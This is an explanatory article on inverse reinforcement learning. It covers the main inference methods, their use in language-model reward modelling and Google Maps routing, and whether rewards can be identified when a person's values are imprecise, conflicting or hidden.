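# Inferring reward functions from human behaviour when values are imprecise or incomplete

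## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. The goals are expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives each state and action a number for how good it is for the person or machine concerned. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

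Engineers have used inverse reinforcement learning to teach helicopters difficult manoeuvres and to recommend driving routes. Some AI researchers also hope to use it to give machines a workable account of what people value, since few people could write one down. That hope depends on a person's behaviour reflecting one consistent reward function, and it is doubtful that everyone has one. Someone may want a commute that is both fast and quiet, for example, without having an exact rate at which they would trade speed for quiet.

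### Decisions over time

Most IRL methods describe the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour they observe, as solving a Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. An MDP of that situation has five parts:

- a set of states, here the positions and speeds of the cars
- a set of actions, such as braking, accelerating or holding speed
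- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (the driver behind may or may not make room)
- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1 today.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there.

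A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The value of a policy π, starting from state s, is the discounted total of reward that someone following it can expect:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. The optimal value V* obeys a rule known as Bellman's equation:

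V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The best action maximises the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the states it leads to. This makes rewards hard to infer from single actions. A driver who dislikes braking, for example, may still brake because a safer gap is coming up behind. An observer therefore has to work out which rewards would make the whole pattern of driving sensible.

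### The missing reward

In IRL, the observer tries to infer the missing reward function of an MDP from a demonstrator's behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions, and usually the transition probabilities and discount factor, and has a set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. The goal is to find the reward function that best explains these trajectories. The classic version assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal for that reward function, or close to it, and the literature calls such a demonstrator an expert. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that this assumption is a serious limitation whenever the person is still learning how to act well.

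The idea has several origins. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one line of work, inverse optimal control, to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman on when a linear control system is optimal. (Arora and Doshi reserve the term "inverse optimal control" for work that aims to recover the expert's policy.) Economists developed the idea separately. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, extended an existing statistical model of one-off choices to choices that unfold over time, and the resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice.

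The economists wanted to predict behaviour under conditions nobody had yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high and so stable that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what owners with the same preferences would do under other rates. By their calculation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

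In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended the methods for training a machine from a skilled person's example and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a human, is pursuing. They also found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that assigns zero reward to everything fits all behaviour equally well.

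### Why not just copy the actions?

Copying a person's behaviour is simpler than inferring a reward function from it. Given enough examples, a program can learn which action goes with which state without assuming that the person is optimising anything. The main argument for inferring a reward function is that it may be a better guide than copied behaviour when circumstances change.

Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function transfers more easily than a policy. A small change in the environment, even in how noisy the transitions are, can make a copied policy useless, while the demonstrator's aims stay the same. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this by Justin Fu and colleagues, who trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot that had learned by imitation failed completely, but the robot developed a new crawling gait when it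 used a reward function that the team had inferred in a form designed to transfer.

An inferred reward function transfers to new settings only if it is correct or nearly so. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car may do well in the city and fail in the countryside if its designers have not separated what drivers want from how city traffic moves. The mistake may not show in the city, because the wrong reward function can fit the driving there perfectly.

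A reward function can also be more compact than a policy. A full policy for the merge needs an instruction for every arrangement of cars, whereas the aims behind it might come down to a few weights on safety, speed and comfort. Ng and Russell thought a reward function was often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", as Rawat and Rust quote them. The helicopter work, for example, used a reward built from 24 features of the flight. Reward functions can lose this advantage at scale, however. A Google Maps model of route preferences, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, has 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

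People also hope that a machine with the right reward function could do better than the person it learned from. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They argue that a machine that follows a person's demonstrations will not usually become strongly superhuman, because the person must already know how to do the task nearly optimally. The method in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* is explicitly meant to improve on the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator were optimal, no policy could do better than theirs by their own reward function in the same environment. Hoping to outperform people therefore assumes that they fall short of their own aims, and an observer then needs some account of how they do so.

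For some purposes the reward function is only a means to a good policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is good enough for flying a helicopter, but not for learning what a person values, because then the reward function is itself the goal.

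### What a single reward function presupposes

Preferences are complete when they rank every pair of options, either placing one above the other or treating the two as equally good. They are transitive when the rankings chain together, so someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, likes tea at least as much as cocoa.

Preferences represented by a single reward function always have both properties, because the function assigns every policy a number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and if x ≥ y and y ≥ z then x ≥ z. Representing a person's preferences with one reward function therefore assumes that the person can compare any two policies and that their preferences contain no cycles.

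*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what the assumption requires. It defines a goal as a preference relation over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and proves that a reward function of the usual kind can represent the goal if and only if the relation satisfies five axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a gamble between an apple and chocolate to a gamble between a banana and chocolate at the same odds. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it. The last axiom fixes how much a preference between two futures shrinks, if at all, when the same step comes before both.

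Completeness allows ties but rules out having no preference at all, not even indifference. Bowling and colleagues point out that someone may be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, and that this indifference is a judgment about the pair. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward function can encode only goals under which everything is comparable. They doubt that this is always appropriate, and ask what common scale could compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. They recommend only that researchers know what they give up when they write down a reward function, and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

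### A commuter with two roads

A small example makes the difference concrete. A commuter can drive to work by motorway or by a country lane, and each route has a score for speed and a score for quiet. The motorway scores (8, 2) and the lane (3, 7). An improved motorway, a little faster and no quieter, would score (9, 2). The reward for a route is

w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the commuter puts on speed. Many IRL methods use rewards of this form, a weighted sum of features. As an MDP the example could hardly be smaller: one state, one action for each route, and a single step, so that discounting plays no part.

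| Route | Reward | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway (8, 2) | 2 + 6w | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Lane (3, 7) | 7 − 4w | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Improved motorway (9, 2) | 2 + 7w | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The motorway scores higher than the lane when 2 + 6w > 7 − 4w, which simplifies to w > 0.5. The improved motorway scores higher than the lane when w > 5/11, or about 0.45.

A precise commuter has one value of w, say 0.7. An observer who sees this commuter take the motorway every morning can conclude only that w is at least 0.5, since 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same drive. But w still has a true value, and the observer could narrow it down by watching the commuter choose from a more informative set of roads. Real people might depart from this standard picture in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse.

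The commuter's values may be imprecise, so that they accept any w from 0.4 to 0.6 as a reasonable way to weigh speed against quiet and regard none of these weights as the correct one. At 0.4 the lane scores one point higher, and at 0.6 the motorway does, so neither route is better overall. The commuter must still choose a route to work, and if they take the motorway on Monday and the lane on Tuesday, an observer who assumes a single w will probably attribute the switch to error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the general point that a fully rational person may look less than rational when they must state a preference between options they cannot compare. It adds that the preference data now used to align AI systems generally come from forced choices of this kind, with no way to answer that the options cannot be compared.

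A person's values may conflict. A commuter might put a weight of exactly 0.9 on speed as a parent who wants to be home for supper, but exactly 0.1 as a patient advised to avoid stress. The two concerns give firm but opposite rankings of the two roads. The average weight of 0.5 would make the roads equally good, which neither concern supports. A commuter with imprecise values would be content with a weight in the middle of the range, but this one might reject it as too low for the first concern and too high for the second.

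People's values may also never show in what they do. Suppose the commuter also cares, with some weight v, about keeping traffic away from schools. Neither road passes a school, so both get the same score for this, say 10. Adding 10v to both rewards doesn't change the gap between them, whatever v is. The commuter may know v precisely and feel no conflict about it. A machine planning a new road past a school would need to know v, but couldn't infer it from the commuter's choices between these two roads.

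## How does standard inverse reinforcement learning find a reward function?

Many reward functions fit any behaviour, so a method for inferring one also needs a rule for choosing among them. The first rule was to pick the reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods treat behaviour as noisy evidence of the reward function and compare reward functions by how probable they make the recorded actions.

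### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an easy case, in which the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that the demonstrator takes the same action, a₁, in every state. Assuming a single action loses no generality, since the observer can renumber the actions in each state (Brown University lecture notes, 2024).

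Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for a₁, P_a the matrix for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The value of the demonstrator's policy is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads:

V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

(I is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1.) The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, so that P₁V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting the expression for V, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) does, gives a test that involves only the rewards and the known transition probabilities:

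(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

A reward function explains the behaviour if and only if it passes this test. For a commuter who always takes the motorway, the test reduces to w ≥ 0.5, as before.

To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell added an objective. In each state, take the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one. Then find the R that maximises

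(sum of these gaps over all states) − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the rewards)

with a cap on the size of any single reward, since otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would make every gap ten times wider. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the two terms as heuristics: the first favours rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from its rivals, and the second favours simple rewards that are zero in most states.

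The commuter example shows how strongly the heuristics affect the inferred reward. The motorway's margin over the lane is (2 + 6w) − (7 − 4w) = 10w − 5, which is largest at w = 1. The rule would therefore select w = 1, which describes a commuter who cares only about speed, although w = 0.6 fits the same drives just as well. The second term doesn't change this result, because the two weights always add up to 1.

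According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives under one reward function. Actual demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the features researchers choose inevitably omit things the demonstrator cared about.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the problem by giving up on finding the true reward. They remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They could, however, list features that matter, such as collisions and lane position, and they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s).

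Under that assumption, an observer can summarise a policy π by its expected feature counts, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever the weights are, so a machine that matches the demonstrator's counts does equally well by a reward function it has never learned. A near match is almost as good. If the machine's counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's counts μ_E, and the weights have total size at most 1, then

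|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The bound holds for every permitted w, so we don't need to know the right one.

The algorithm finds such a policy by repeated guessing:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
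3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some random mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng prove that it always stops, and they bound the number of demonstrations it needs. With five features, for example, about 5,300 recorded trajectories are enough to be 95% sure of losing no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward, however many states there are. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the part of it that the features don't capture.

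Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and the lane on the rest, with average scores of 6.65 for speed and 3.35 for quiet. If the algorithm starts with the lane, its first guess at the weights rewards speed and penalises quiet, and the best policy for those weights is the motorway. No weights now give the commuter's averages a higher score than both roads, so the algorithm stops and returns a mixture that takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and the lane on 27%. This mixture matches the commuter's averages exactly, but the only weights the algorithm tried describe someone who dislikes quiet. The mixture also reproduces the commuter's inconsistency, including any mornings on which they made a mistake.

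### Treating behaviour as noisy

To learn from that 73%, an observer needs an account of why the commuter doesn't always choose the same road. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational or softmax choice. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ), summed over all options b

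Q(a) is the value of option a, including what it leads to later, and σ is the scale of the noise. The person nearly always picks the best option when σ is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very large.

With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the gap in value divided by σ. The odds of the motorway are 0.73 to 0.27, and the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is almost exactly 1. If σ is 1, the motorway must be worth 1 more than the lane:

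10w − 5 = 1, so w = 0.6

A commuter who occasionally takes the lane reveals how close the two roads are in reward, unlike one who always takes the motorway. But the precision of this estimate comes from the assumed noise. If σ were 2, the same 73% would imply a gap of 2 and a weight of 0.7.

Ziebart and colleagues brought this model to whole journeys in 2008 with maximum entropy IRL. They wanted to match feature counts, as Abbeel and Ng had done, but many different probability distributions over routes produce the same counts. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow and so adds the least to what the data require. For a weighted sum of features, in a setting where actions have certain outcomes, the result is

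P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward along the trajectory)

Fitting the weights then becomes a standard statistical problem: find the values that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight has a simple form:

slope = observed feature count − feature count the model expects

If drivers spend more of their time on main roads than the model predicts, the weight on main roads goes up. At w = 0.5, the model predicts that the commuter will take each road half the time, with an average speed score of 5.5 and an average quiet score of 4.5. The observed averages are 6.65 and 3.35, so the weight on speed goes up and the weight on quiet goes down. The adjustment stops at w = 0.6, where the predicted averages equal the observed ones. For linear rewards, maximising entropy and maximising likelihood give the same answer.

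Journeys are harder than single choices because a road network contains far too many routes to list. The algorithm instead works backwards from the destination, computing a softened version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summed over actions a

The backward pass replaces the value of the best action with a smooth combination of all the actions' values that gives more weight to the better ones. A forward pass then computes how often the resulting policy visits each road, which gives the expected counts. The program adjusts the weights and repeats both passes until the expected counts match the observed ones. Ziebart's team fitted such a model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

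When outcomes are uncertain, the entropy over trajectories in the 2008 formula includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the person. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the actions, a version called maximum causal entropy.

### A distribution over reward functions

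All of these methods return a single answer, and none of them reports how sure the observer should be of it. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir addressed this in 2007 with Bayesian IRL. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), comes from the noisily rational model. Combining it with a prior gives a posterior, a distribution in which better-fitting rewards have more weight. There are usually too many possible reward functions to calculate the posterior exactly, so the algorithm samples them in proportion to their posterior probability.

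Suppose that σ is 1 and that, before we observe the commuter, every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the commuter takes the motorway on 11 of 15 mornings, there is a 95% probability that w lies between about 0.50 and 0.74. If the commuter takes it on 73 of 100 mornings, the range narrows to between about 0.56 and 0.65. The estimate is about 0.6 in both cases, but it is much more reliable after 100 mornings.

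According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method finds the most probable reward under a Bayesian prior that most rewards are at or near zero. The preference for simple rewards was therefore an assumption about the demonstrator, although the algorithm used it as a tie-breaker.

Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL both use exponentials, but they make different assumptions about what people expect of their own future choices. Suppose a road forks, with the left branch leading straight to work and the right branch soon splitting into two roads, and all three complete routes are equally good. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third, so two thirds of drivers turn right. The original Bayesian model assumes that drivers value each turn as if they would choose perfectly afterwards, so the two turns have equal value and half the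 drivers go each way. An observer who sees two thirds turn right would infer from maximum entropy IRL that the routes are equally good, but from the Bayesian model that drivers prefer the right-hand routes. Rawat and Rust call the Bayesian model's tendency to favour paths with fewer branches "label bias".

### Logit models and pairwise comparisons

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 model, a person always picks the option with the highest reward, but the observer cannot see everything that affects that reward. The person's reward for option a is r(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a temporary influence known only to them. If these hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the observed choices follow the softmax formula exactly. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and Rust extended it to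 decisions over time.

The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but what a machine should do depends on which is true, and we cannot tell that from the 73% alone. On Ramachandran and Amir's reading, the commuter's trips down the lane are errors. A helpful car would take the motorway every day, which gives an average reward of 5.6 at w = 0.6, compared with 5.33 for the commuter's own mixture of routes. On McFadden's reading, the commuter may have had a headache on those mornings and chosen correctly, in which case a car that overrode the choice would make them worse off.

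The same formula is the basis for a common way of training language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a neural network that assigns each response a number, so that the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that people prefer 73% of the time should score 1 point higher than the other, and one they prefer 88% of the time should score 2 points higher. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well.

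Learning a reward function from people's comparisons of responses is close to IRL, but simpler. People compare finished pieces of text, so the developer doesn't have to model how they plan ahead. The method still assumes that their choices follow from a score for each response plus noise of a known form.

### Google Maps

The Google Maps model of route preferences is the largest published test of these methods. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. They trained on 110 million trips by people using the app for navigation and held back another 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments.

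Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments, one for each segment on the map. The rest belong to a neural network that scores each segment from features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

"Route quality", which improved by 16 to 24%, is the share of trips on which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. The baseline was the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the team had results from only nine test cities.

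Exact matching is strict, since a one-block detour counts as a failure. The worldwide score for cars rose only from 0.69 to 0.72 on a more lenient measure, the overlap between the recommended and actual routes. Neither score measures whether drivers were happier with the new routes. The recorded trips may also partly reflect the app's earlier suggestions, since people were following its directions at the time.

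The study is also useful because Barnes and colleagues ran the main families of methods on the same data. These are the exact-match rates for cars in the nine test cities:

| Method | Simple weighted sum of features | Best reward model tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route plus penalties | 42.7% | not applicable |
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian (most probable reward only) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
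| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| The team's new method | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The noisy-choice methods beat the margin method, as Ziebart's criticism would suggest, but their results hardly differed from each other. A richer reward function made much more difference than which noisy-choice method was used.

The team's method, receding horizon inverse planning, combines the others. It assumes that a driver weighs up all possible routes for the next few steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. If the driver weighs up routes for zero steps, the method becomes a margin method. One step makes it Bayesian IRL, and unlimited steps make it maximum entropy IRL. Using ten steps gave the best routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering many routes nearby and approximating beyond that,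 but an advantage of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for it.

Some of the learned rewards have nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and drivers used the road anyway. The model fitted their behaviour by giving that segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, it gave a large negative reward to a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections improve the directions, but they show that an inferred reward function reflects both what people want and errors in the observer's model of the world. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't match users' true preferences.

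### Larger problems and language models

Much of the computation in IRL goes into solving a whole planning problem each time the program adjusts the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids this repeated planning and speeds up estimation by as much as a thousandfold. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Enoch Kang and colleagues also aimed at reducing this computation, trains two neural networks on recorded behaviour without needing to know the transition probabilities. Kang's team proved that it converges on the right answer if the networks are flexible enough and the reward of one action in each state is already known.

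Neural networks also let researchers use raw text as part of the state. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) inferred what keeps people reading serialised fiction by analysing the text of the chapters and readers' decisions to continue or stop. Someone may read a dull chapter because they enjoy it more than the observer would expect or because they are looking forward to the next one. To separate the two, the researchers assumed that stopping has a reward of zero. They found that giving eager customers free access to weaker chapters can increase those customers' later purchases.

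For language models, a theoretical result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes the distinction between IRL and imitation much less sharp. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a form of IRL that looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible noisy policy. They prove that, when each action has only one possible outcome, this is the same problem as finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Writing text meets that condition because the next state is the text so far plus the word or word fragment the model adds.

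They also prove a converse, that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations is equivalent to IRL with rewards of the form β log p(a | s), where p is the policy's probability for the action and β is the scale of the noise. Training a language model to predict human-written text can thus count as IRL, with a reward function that gives more likely words a higher score. This reward describes the writing but doesn't separate the writer's aims from their habits. To learn more than a copy of the behaviour, a researcher has to restrict the form the reward can take, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features.

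For rewards of that restricted kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the gap between the learned behaviour and the best the model can achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. In earlier guarantees for IRL, it shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. The new guarantee holds even if no reward function in the chosen family explains the demonstrator's behaviour. In that case, more data brings the estimate closer to the best-fitting reward in the family, which may still be a poor account of what the person values.

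### What the methods assume

For all their differences, these methods rest on three assumptions when observers use them to learn what a person values:

- **There is one true reward function.** Bayesian IRL returns many candidates, but only because the observer doesn't yet know which is right. If the commuter kept to 73% for 10,000 mornings, the posterior would settle within about 0.005 of w = 0.6, even if the commuter regarded every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable.
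- **The observer knows how rewards lead to actions.** The link may be perfect choice, softmax noise or a mixture of planning styles. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) accordingly defines IRL as inferring a reward function from a policy that was computed from it.
- **The person's values stay the same while the observer collects data.** Pooling 100 mornings into one figure of 73% makes sense only if the same w lay behind each of them. A commuter who cared mostly about speed until a doctor advised them to avoid stress could produce the same total, and the estimate of 0.6 would describe them neither before nor after the advice.

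## How much does an ideal expert's behaviour reveal about the reward?

Suppose the demonstrator has one fixed reward function, the observer knows exactly how it leads to actions, and there are enough recordings to work out the demonstrator's whole policy. Many reward functions would still fit that policy. Some differences between them never have any effect, but others matter when a machine uses the inferred reward in a new setting.

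### Zero, constants and scale

If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, a reward of zero everywhere fits the behaviour. So does a reward of one for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and zero for any other action, but this only restates the policy.

Adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best either, because it adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy. This assumes that the decisions never end. If a trip can finish, an extra point per step favours longer trips. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also keeps the policies in the same order.

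Noisily rational behaviour reveals more about the reward than an ideal expert's behaviour does. Someone with a reward of zero everywhere would choose at random, so an observer who sees the commuter take the motorway on 73% of mornings can rule that reward out. The observer can also work out the scale of the rewards, but only if they know σ, the scale of the noise, because doubling the rewards and σ together leaves every choice probability unchanged.

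The commuter example avoids these problems by assumption. Its two weights add up to 1, which fixes the scale, and its formula has no constant term, so only w is left to infer.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

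R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(Here the reward may also depend on s′, the state that the action leads to.) Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

This sum telescopes, because the γΦ(s₁) in one bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and the same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and each later term. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total change is therefore −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person starts. It is the same for every policy, so the optimal ones remain optimal. Noisy choices don't change either, because the values of all the actions in any given state shift by the same amount.

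Suppose the country lane passes through a village, so that the drive has two steps. Let the potential be 5 in the village and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points for driving into the village and takes away 5 points for driving out. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain. A commuter who enjoys arriving in the village and dislikes leaving it by these amounts therefore drives just like one who doesn't care about the village.

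### One policy, any value function

How much freedom remains if the demonstrator is noisily rational? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer this for a person who maximises reward plus σ times the entropy of their choices. This "entropy-regularised" choice is the maximum causal entropy model, and it leads to the softmax formula. Taking logarithms of that formula gives

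σ log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

The observer knows π, P, γ and σ, but not R or V, the softened value function. Rearranging, and writing v for a guess at V, gives

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Cao et al. prove that, for any v that assigns a number to each state, the formula gives the one reward function with those numbers as its state values and the observed policy as its best policy. The policy alone therefore gives no information about how valuable any state is.

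Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, leaving 10 unknowns, one for each state. The v terms in the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity for this kind of demonstrator.

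Setting v to zero everywhere gives R = σ log π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a reward of this form to show that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations is equivalent to a kind of IRL. Setting v to zero implies that the person cares only about the present step, so a driver who takes a slip road just to reach the motorway would appear to like slip roads. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such short-sightedness.

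### A second environment or discount factor

An observer may not be able to tell whether a person chose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Watching someone with the same rewards but a different discount factor can help separate the two. For example, the shaped reward gives 4.5 points for arriving at the village and −5 for leaving. To a driver with γ = 0.5, the loss counts as only 2.5, so the village makes the lane 2 points more attractive. If the village has no effect on this driver's choices, the observer can discard that reward.

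In general, each demonstrator supplies one version of the formula for R, with their own policy and unknown value function. If both share the same R, the two versions must be equal, which gives

σ log [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)] = [γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s)] − [γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) − v₂(s)]

The unknown reward has dropped out, leaving n × k equations in only 2n unknowns for n states and k actions. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments or discount factors differ enough that the equations leave no freedom in the values except for adding a constant, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, unless no reward fits both people. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same condition in terms of shaping. The observer cannot identify the reward if shaping it with one potential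 in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same function.

That condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. When the two people differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to whether different actions lead to sufficiently different places.

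Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Using only the policy for γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true ones. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

In practice, though, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are nearly alike. Rolland and colleagues also prove that, however many people the observer watches, the reward is never fully identifiable when part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A commuter's choice of road doesn't affect whether it rains, so it can show whether rain makes them prefer the motorway, but not how much worse they find a wet morning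 than a dry one.

The assumption of a shared reward is also demanding when the demonstrators are people. Two commuters with different patience may have different tastes too.

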